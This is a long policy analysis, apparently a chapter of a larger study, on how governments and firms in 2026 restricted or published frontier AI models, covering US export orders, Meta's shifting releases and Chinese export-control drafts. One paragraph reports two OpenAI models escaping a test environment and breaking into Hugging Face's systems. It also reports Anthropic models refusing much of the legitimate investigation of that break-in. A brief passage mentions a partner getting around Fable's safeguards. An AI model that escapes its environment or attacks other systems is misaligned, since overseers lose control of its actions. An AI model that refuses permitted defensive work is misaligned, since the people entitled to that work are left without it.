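*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Sacks's claim that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. It also includes Anthropic's reply that the method was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (The Independent, 2026) reports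 that researchers and executives from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom signed an open letter calling the order dangerous because it took the best tools away from defenders.

On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Less than three weeks after the first letter, it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

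The episode is ambiguous evidence that the government is willing to control dangerous capabilities, because the government was already feuding with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrating the June order as proof that the label was right.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence because the company had no such feud. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a pro-Trump political fund in January. Yet on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default,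 according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but it wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, subject to judicial review and mandatory disclosure.

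Some companies came to want formal rules too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and that parts of it now missed Biden-style regulation. Companies can plan around a published rule more easily than around an unexpected government letter. This weakens the assumption that organised interests always oppose controls.

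The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

### The July campaign for open weights

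Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 were closed. The administration turned to open models in July 2026, after Moonshot published Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Officials reportedly discussed banning Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine them for stolen intellectual property and might sanction their developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

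The industry replied on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Anthropic declined to sign. It says that open models let a hospital or a start-up build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. It concedes that publishing weights carries real risks, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

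The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* later counted 77. Many had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Tom's Hardware observes that businesses running open models, unlike Google and Amazon, don't have their own chips to use instead. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese competition could bring prices down. Forlini suspects that OpenAI, which signed later, worried that officials would decide which models it could offer.

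These interests do not make the arguments wrong. But a rule limited to the few most dangerous models would leave the other benefits largely intact, so only the security argument applies directly to it.

Supporters of open weights gained an example that same month, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the letter's signatories. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face turned instead to a compressed version of the open model GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguards on closed models can harm security.

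A piece in Lawfare treats the same break-in as a warning that open models will probably be capable of similar hacking before long. The attack involved GPT-5.6 and a stronger unreleased model. Both readings can be right, because the investigation shows that a model at GLM-5.2's level can be valuable to defenders, but not that anyone should publish one capable of the attack. Developers of closed models could also offer vetted investigators a version with fewer refusals, although a company under attack may not have time to apply for it.

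### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the worst case may be a model trained in secret for an army. His second fear is misuse by attackers. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help against misuse either, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

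Amodei proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where defences take years to build. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a model is released.

The proposal also suits Anthropic's business, since less computing power and less distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors. It is also closer to a ban than it first appears. In an essay written days before the June order, Amodei said the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous. That would let the government forbid publishing an open model's weights, but only if the model failed testing. But an American testing law would not bind Moonshot, and Amodei accepted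 that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because it would suffer from them too.

### No wish, no power, or fear of acting alone

The claim that governments lack the will to control AI can refer to several different obstacles. In 2025, the main obstacle was that American officials did not want to restrict models. Evidence of danger can change officials' minds, as Mythos did.

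A government that wants to act may still lack the legal power. Trump could not have created a mandatory licensing system in June by executive order alone. Just Security argued that courts would quickly have stopped one that had no plausible basis in statute. The letter to Anthropic relied on export law instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this was a doubtful use of that law. One of the two provisions the Commerce Department cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreigners. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The House's January bill on remote access also suggests that lawmakers thought the department had no power over it.

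Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that a foreign customer could distil the model and so, in effect, take it abroad. Export rules treat showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but not handing over the finished program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. By analogy, a model's answers should not count as the model. The article adds that the Diffusion rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the administration dropped the rule. That category would not have covered Anthropic's customers, who never receive the weights, but dropping it in 2025 narrowed the government's options in 2026.

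The law is even less favourable to controls on publishing weights. Export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only limited room to regulate. Congress could supply some of the missing authority, though no statute can override the Constitution. The Center for American Progress lists the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to do so.

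The third obstacle is fear of acting alone, which appeared in Trump's reason for postponing the June order. RANE warned that limiting releases could let Chinese competitors win. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that restricting American open models would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. Chinese models already accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year.

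Inspections that catch cheating early could reduce this fear. Suppose a government values restraint by both sides at 1, restraint by itself alone at −3, and carrying on as before at 0. If the other side will show restraint with probability p, the expected value of restraint is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. If inspections would reveal cheating early enough to cut the loss from 3 to 1, p only needs to be above 0.5. Early detection can therefore make an agreement more attractive even if governments don't trust each other any more than before.

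International efforts have not come close to that. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. An incident channel can keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what they build or publish.

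In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), but his appeal is not binding.

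### How long the unwillingness lasted

The United States refused to restrict models for thirteen months, from the announcement that the Diffusion rule would be rescinded to the letter to Anthropic. The same president was in office throughout, and Congress had passed no law requiring the change in policy. A model's demonstrated hacking ability persuaded officials who had campaigned against regulation, without a disaster of the kind Alexander expected.

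The new willingness to impose controls was uneven. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks and held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for only twelve days. It tightened the rules on rented chips in November. Officials had also discussed a ban on Chinese models in July, but Zhou reported in the autumn that Washington was not banning them.

Closed American models were the easiest to restrict. One letter was enough to take Anthropic's offline, because the company still had the only authorised copies and could switch them off. To restrict open weights, the government would have had to confront a much larger coalition with weaker legal authority behind it, and American law would not have reached foreign publishers. This record shows that governments are sometimes willing to restrict AI models, but it gives little reason to expect them to restrict open ones.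 Officials have not yet had to respond to an open model that alarmed them as much as Mythos did.

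## Meta's changing decisions to publish or withhold its models

As long as governments do not restrict open models, each developer decides for itself whether to publish its models. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the clearest example of how free that decision is. Under the same chief executive, it published its best model, later withheld its best model, and then went back to publishing some of its models.

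Mark Zuckerberg and his colleagues have given commercial, competitive, safety and ideological reasons for publishing or withholding Meta's models. These statements are weak evidence of motive, since any company prefers to give reasons that make it look good. The licence terms, the timing and the choice of which models to withhold are often better evidence.

### From LLaMA to Llama 3

When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it approved applicants case by case and allowed only non-commercial research, which it said would prevent misuse. The terms also stopped rivals from building products on the model. The leak described earlier made both restrictions largely pointless within a week. Meta did not intend the leak, but it risked one by sending complete weights to many outsiders instead of letting them use the model through an API.

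Five months later, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission, and the licence barred everyone from using the model's output to improve competing models. Few companies other than Meta's largest rivals had that many users, so the permission requirement is good evidence of a competitive motive. There is also some evidence of a safety motive. Meta withheld one of the four sizes, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to test it thoroughly against misuse, although it published a version twice as large.

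Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and a much larger version, Llama 3.1 405B, in July. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, each was the leading open model at the time. Zuckerberg published an essay with the July release, and Meta's *Open source AI* still quotes his belief that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future". He argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that closing models would not keep them from China because China was good at espionage.

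He also had business reasons for publishing the models. Meta did not sell access to them, so giving them away cost it little revenue. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had hurt the company, and it did not want to depend on another company's closed platform. He thought publishing any one model gave away little advantage because the field was so competitive.

These reasons explain why Meta published its best models when OpenAI, whose income depended on selling access, did not. They also imply that Meta would have less reason to publish if it started selling access too. Zuckerberg had also said in an interview that spring that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible.

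### The turn to closed models

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Critics accused the company of letting test answers into the training data, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed banning some open releases.

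At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta might have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Fortune (2025) read as a sign that it was preparing to scale back open-sourcing. He cited the risks of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything. On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models had become too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

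Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 but kept the weights private. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) does not explain why. It reports that the model was within safe margins "given its deployment context", and attributes the model's refusals of requests about biological and chemical weapons partly to guardrails around it. People who download weights can leave such guardrails off, so the finding may not apply to an open release.

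Wang later gave safety as the reason. According to BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a second-hand summary of an interview, he said Muse Spark had triggered safety checks on biochemistry, hacking and loss of control, and that any open release would depend on passing rigorous security evaluations. His account seems to conflict with the April announcement, which said the model lacked the abilities or tendencies needed to pose the hacking and loss-of-control threats. Wang may have meant results from before Meta added its safeguards.

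Withholding the weights probably did little to limit what attackers could obtain. SemiAnalysis notes that Muse Spark did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open models released at about the same time. But general benchmarks do not measure how much a model could help someone make biological weapons, so Muse Spark could have been more dangerous in that respect than its overall scores suggest.

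The commercial motive has better support. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says the new laboratory prioritised models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. Meta at first offered programmers only a private preview of Muse Spark, which made it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, according to Fortune (2026). It then priced Muse Spark 1.1 below those rivals' models. Meta had started selling access and stopped publishing its best model, much as the reasons it gave in 2024 implied.

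Meta never presented the change as permanent. On the day Muse Spark launched, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

### The partial return

The first of these was Muse Glimmer, which Meta published on 10 August 2026. It is small enough to run on a computer with one graphics card. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) links the release to demand for models that run on people's own devices, and to Chinese companies' lead in open-weight models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) attributes it to a struggling strategy. Whatever the reason, Meta gave away little that it could have sold to customers who wanted the best models, because Muse Glimmer is so small.

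The same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which promises more open models and argues that the United States should lead in them. It also says that no single person should decide how superintelligence is deployed, so Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This formally limits Zuckerberg's control over releases, but he holds most of the votes that elect the board.

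On 2 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 as a product without deciding whether to publish its weights, though it still planned to publish version 1.2. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports Wang's view that 1.3 was better than any Chinese model. She also points out that the European Union's AI Act does not extend its open-source exemption to models that pose systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a frontier model would not have qualified Meta for the exemption. Meta gave no reason for the delay. It may have wanted to protect its lead or to finish testing, and its plan to publish the older model first fits both explanations.

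Later that month, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that some laboratories were training more advanced models without releasing them, which he called "quite dangerous". Meta's own practice differed somewhat, since people could use 1.3. But The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* noted that his case for wide access did not mean all of it would be open.

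Meta released the larger open model on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta said the model rivalled leading Chinese open models and sometimes beat them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). As with Llama 2, Meta kept some commercial advantage through the licence, which has limited commercial terms that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

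The announcement says that Muse Spark Open received extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met Meta's thresholds for release. Wang's condition seems to have had some effect. But the announcement mentions no test of what the model could do after hostile retraining had removed those safeguards. Meta also published the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised to release later.

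### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI has reversed its policy too. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, but published it in stages over nine months. It kept the weights of its later flagship language models private, but in August 2025 it published those of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model under a permissive licence.

The timing of OpenAI's change of position shows the competitive motive. In January 2025, less than two weeks after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its R1 model, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source and needed a different strategy. He later presented gpt-oss as a way for the world to build on American technology based on democratic values.

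OpenAI's conduct, including the hostile retraining described earlier, is also evidence that it took safety seriously. In July, Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss for further tests, saying the company could not take the weights back once they were out. But two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released its most valuable product, the much stronger GPT-5, as a closed model.

Such reversals apply only to future models. Every Llama model that Meta had published remained available after it turned to closed ones in 2026.

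### Did competition leave Meta a choice?

One objection is that calling these decisions choices exaggerates how much freedom the companies had. Chinese laboratories were giving away strong models. If Meta had kept all its models closed, developers who had built on Llama would have moved to Chinese models, and Meta would have lost influence over the tools they used. Meta also could not easily win customers with a closed model that was worse than free ones.

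This pressure was real and probably explains much of the timing. But Meta faced strong Chinese open models both in April 2026, when it withheld Muse Spark, and in August, when it returned to open weights. Competition did increase between those months, especially after Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. That changed what Meta stood to gain from publishing, but Meta could still refuse. It still withheld the weights of 1.3, and Anthropic, in the same market, has kept its Claude models closed throughout.

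Meta was also freer than most companies to withhold its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, points out that Meta's advertising revenue can subsidise its models, an advantage over laboratories that depend on subscriptions and API sales. A start-up with one product and a few months of cash might have had no realistic alternative to publishing, but Meta could have withstood the loss of some developers. And because Zuckerberg controls the company, shareholders could not have forced him to publish.

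In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that rivals were so close that publishing gave little away. In August 2026 he wrote that they copied innovations within months, which made even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Close competition can therefore be a reason either to publish the best model or to withhold it, so competition alone cannot have dictated either decision.

These decisions show that Meta contributed voluntarily to the spread of AI capabilities. Withholding a model might not have kept its capabilities scarce, though, since another laboratory might have published an equivalent.

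### Release as a guard against concentrated power

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg argues that publishing models is the responsible choice. He holds that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers trained it. He thinks safety has to come from many people and institutions that have their own AI and check one another, as they do in a democracy. He therefore considers it most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

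He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he argues that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems.

The fear of concentrated power is reasonable, and the letter that took Anthropic's two best models offline in June 2026 supports it. No government could have taken a model offline if it were on thousands of private machines. Someone who worries more about an oppressive state than about terrorists could accept some misuse in exchange for that independence.

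But much of the essay argues for wide access, which is not the same as open weights. Meta plans to reach billions of people mainly through free services, whose users depend on Meta much as Claude users depend on Anthropic. Users gain control only if Meta publishes the weights, and the weights do not come with computing power. Zuckerberg expects defenders to stay ahead of criminals partly because defenders will have more computing power. By the same logic, the companies and governments that own the largest data centres would stay ahead of ordinary users even if everyone had the same model.

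He accepts that a self-improving AI could become so efficient that it overpowered everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. To prevent this, he proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to devote most of it to people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on the restraint of a few large companies, which he set out to avoid.

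In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a technology columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic doubts that spreading a superweapon makes people safer. He compares AI to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where one dynasty rules through a near-monopoly on them until it splits, leaving both sides with dragons and leading to civil war. The analogy proves no more than Zuckerberg's lawyer example does, but it is a reminder that powerful rivals may fight instead of holding each other in check.

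Wide access to a model helps defend against its misuse only if having the model protects the victim. A lawyer can use the same model as an opponent to argue before a judge, and a company can use a hacking model to repair its own software. But a person infected with an engineered virus gains nothing from having the model that helped to design it. Zuckerberg is more cautious about this kind of threat. He suggests controlling dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster, and says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. But by then it would be too late to withdraw an open model that had caused the harm.

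Some critics doubt that Meta believes its own argument. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* compares Meta's advertisements for open AI with its 2020 campaign, in which Meta claimed to be standing up to Apple for small businesses while Apple's privacy changes threatened Meta's own advertising revenue. Meta's self-interest is a reason to check whether it follows its argument when doing so would hurt its business, though it does not make the argument wrong. One such case would be publishing the weights of its best model while that model is ahead of every open rival, which Meta has not yet done with a Muse model.

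## Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and whether Beijing could stop them

Meta returned to open weights partly because Chinese companies had taken the lead in them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. The best known are Alibaba, a shopping and cloud-computing company that makes the Qwen models, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu, the maker of GLM). *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million, so it is not obvious why anyone would give one away.

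### What the laboratories gain

A common explanation is that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve their users. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. A start-up has to divide its chips between training its next model and answering customers' requests. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines or on another company's cloud, which leaves the start-up more chips for training.

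Kotasthane and colleagues reject the explanation that Chinese laboratories publish their weights because they are short of chips. They say that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity for running models, which older chips can do well enough. They also point out that Alibaba, which has the most AI chips in China, publishes more than anyone else, whereas some start-ups with few chips first tried to keep their models closed. But Alibaba, unlike the start-ups, rents out servers on which developers run its free models, which gives it a reason to publish. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. A shortage of chips could still be a reason for a company with no cloud business to publish.

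Chinese companies also need foreigners to trust them. Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but Li Zixuan, its director of product, said that DeepSeek's success with its open R1 model changed the managers' minds. He also said that a Chinese company could not enter the American market with a closed model, because "people just don't accept your API". An American business unwilling to send its data to a Chinese server may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers.

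Publishing also builds a laboratory's reputation. Liang said in 2024 that open source was more a cultural practice than a commercial one, and that contributing to it earned respect. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how an open release could help them attract investors and staff.

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that open release was something laggards did and that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational. In August 2025, after Moonshot had published Kimi K2, he called the decision a mixture of belief and strategy. He said that publishing did not improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers who would build specialised products on it, such as a legal assistant.

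Kimi K3 fits his earlier view less well. When Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, it beat every rival in blind tests of website coding, and Moonshot still published the weights eleven days later. But K3 led in only one kind of work, so Moonshot has not yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of a model that is clearly the best in the world.

Free models also limit what American companies can charge, as long as they are good enough for most commercial work, even if they are not the best. Lower prices leave the American laboratories with less money to train their next models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. This is good evidence that customers switched, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies published their models to hurt their rivals.

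Chinese chipmakers also benefit. Much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so moving to other chips is expensive. Once a model's weights are public, Huawei can tune its chips and software to that model. Liang told investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Since most of this benefit goes to chipmakers, it explains the government's support for open weights better than it explains a start-up's decision to publish.

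### Companies that chose differently

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published the weights of most Qwen models, but it sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang think this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

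Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such changes of policy partly to competition from successful open models.

This variety is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing orders companies to publish. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, though they describe plenty of support for the industry. Some provincial governments, for instance, give out vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost of training a model in the cloud. The variety also suggests that competition leaves companies some freedom over whether to publish, since ByteDance competes with the same free models as Baidu does but has kept its own closed.

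### Whether Beijing could stop them

Beijing already had legal tools. *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the law firm Han Kun for AI companies expanding abroad, describes two partly overlapping systems in force by April 2026. One requires licences to export technologies on an official list, and the other controls goods, technologies and services with military uses. The government also knows who the developers are, because companies had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator by early 2026.

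Webster is therefore certain that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Inaction can also mean that officials have not noticed a problem or cannot agree about it. Those explanations are less likely for K3, because officials were already talking to other companies about limits on advanced models in early July, weeks before Moonshot published the weights.

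Officials had reasons to accept some risk. Chinese models bring the country prestige and business abroad, and the government wants to supply AI to poorer countries. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier. The new organization mainly offers access to models instead of loans.

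Chinese scholars also defend open weights on grounds of sovereignty. If ministries, banks and the army hold a model's weights, they can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. This is a good argument for giving those institutions the weights, but not for publishing them, since Alibaba could give the defence ministry a closed model's weights without posting them on Hugging Face.

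Webster considers two dangers that might change the government's mind. He doubts that the first, dissidents using open models to organise against the Communist Party, worries officials much. Anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China has to get through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. He thinks the second, cyberattacks on Chinese interests, could well lead to restrictions but evidently had not done so by August.

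As evidence on that danger, he cites a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 by British and American government testers, which rated its offensive hacking abilities as significantly behind the frontier. This helps to explain why Beijing allowed the release. But to measure what the release adds to the risk, it would be more useful to compare K3's hacking abilities with those of the best open model attackers already had than with those of the best closed models, which have safeguards and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks.

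A senior engineer at Z.AI gave Cheung and Wang a different reason not to worry. He said that few people had enough computing power to run such a model at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which had enough, already had better models. That may be true of an attack that needs thousands of copies of the model, but a criminal group may need only one copy to do harm.

Other observers expect Beijing to become less tolerant. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China might judge open models too dangerous once they approached the abilities of Mythos. Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028, for more commercial reasons. They think that by then a few companies may dominate the Chinese market and foreign users may depend on Chinese technology,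 so the state would gain less from giving away the best models.

### Meetings and proposals

The government began preparing rules much sooner than that. According to Stratfor's *China* (2026), Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that officials had met AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly open-weight ones too. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

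Chinese legal scholars had been proposing different rules for different kinds of model. At a meeting in May organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with regulators.
- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
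- Technology central to national security would normally stay closed, or its developers could open it only in a limited and strictly controlled way.

The legal scholar Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, which is close to the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Huang would also forbid publishing models that could be used to find flaws in computer systems. That would be a much wider ban, since the same skill is useful for ordinary programming.

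In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), companies may not export technologies in the first part of the catalogue and need permission to export those in the second. The ministries have often used it to protect industries in which China leads. In July 2025, for example, they added several methods of making lithium-ion batteries.

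The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code. It would also prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and of advanced AI agents designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. The restricted list includes AI tools for finding software flaws, models trained on the less sensitive category of "important" data, and some chip designs.

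The restricted list also includes very large models. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the threshold as 2 trillion parameters. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists other criteria, including more than 10^26 computational operations and abilities among the world's ten best.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. More models will therefore exceed the limits on parameters and computation as companies build larger clusters, but those limits will not cover small models that perform unusually well, as Z.AI says its GLM-5.4 does. The criterion based on abilities could cover such a model if meeting any one criterion is enough.

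According to commerce ministry answers reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the rules would apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. The treatment of a restricted model would therefore depend on how it reached foreign users.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
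| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| As newly published weights | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Licence needed |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says that under the simplified procedure, companies could usually export as soon as they applied.

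Publishing a restricted model for everyone would therefore be easier than installing it for one foreign bank. That is a poor way to prevent misuse, since criminals can download the published model, but it makes more sense if the ministry mainly wants to stop companies from selling valuable technology to particular foreign buyers while letting Chinese models keep spreading.

Preventing misuse seems to be one aim of the draft. The ministry says that AI technology for generating malicious code could endanger China and humanity if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained it. If officials decided that a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills counted as prohibited technology, no automatic licence would be available, and publishing its weights could become illegal. Officials have not had to make that decision in public.

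The draft is milder than Chen's proposal, which would require a security assessment of frontier models before release. But a Chinese company would still need a licence before publishing a restricted model, whereas the American AI Diffusion rule exempted published weights. An automatic licence would give the government advance notice of a release, and the ministry could later make such licences harder to get. The ministry has said it will keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops.

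### What has happened since October

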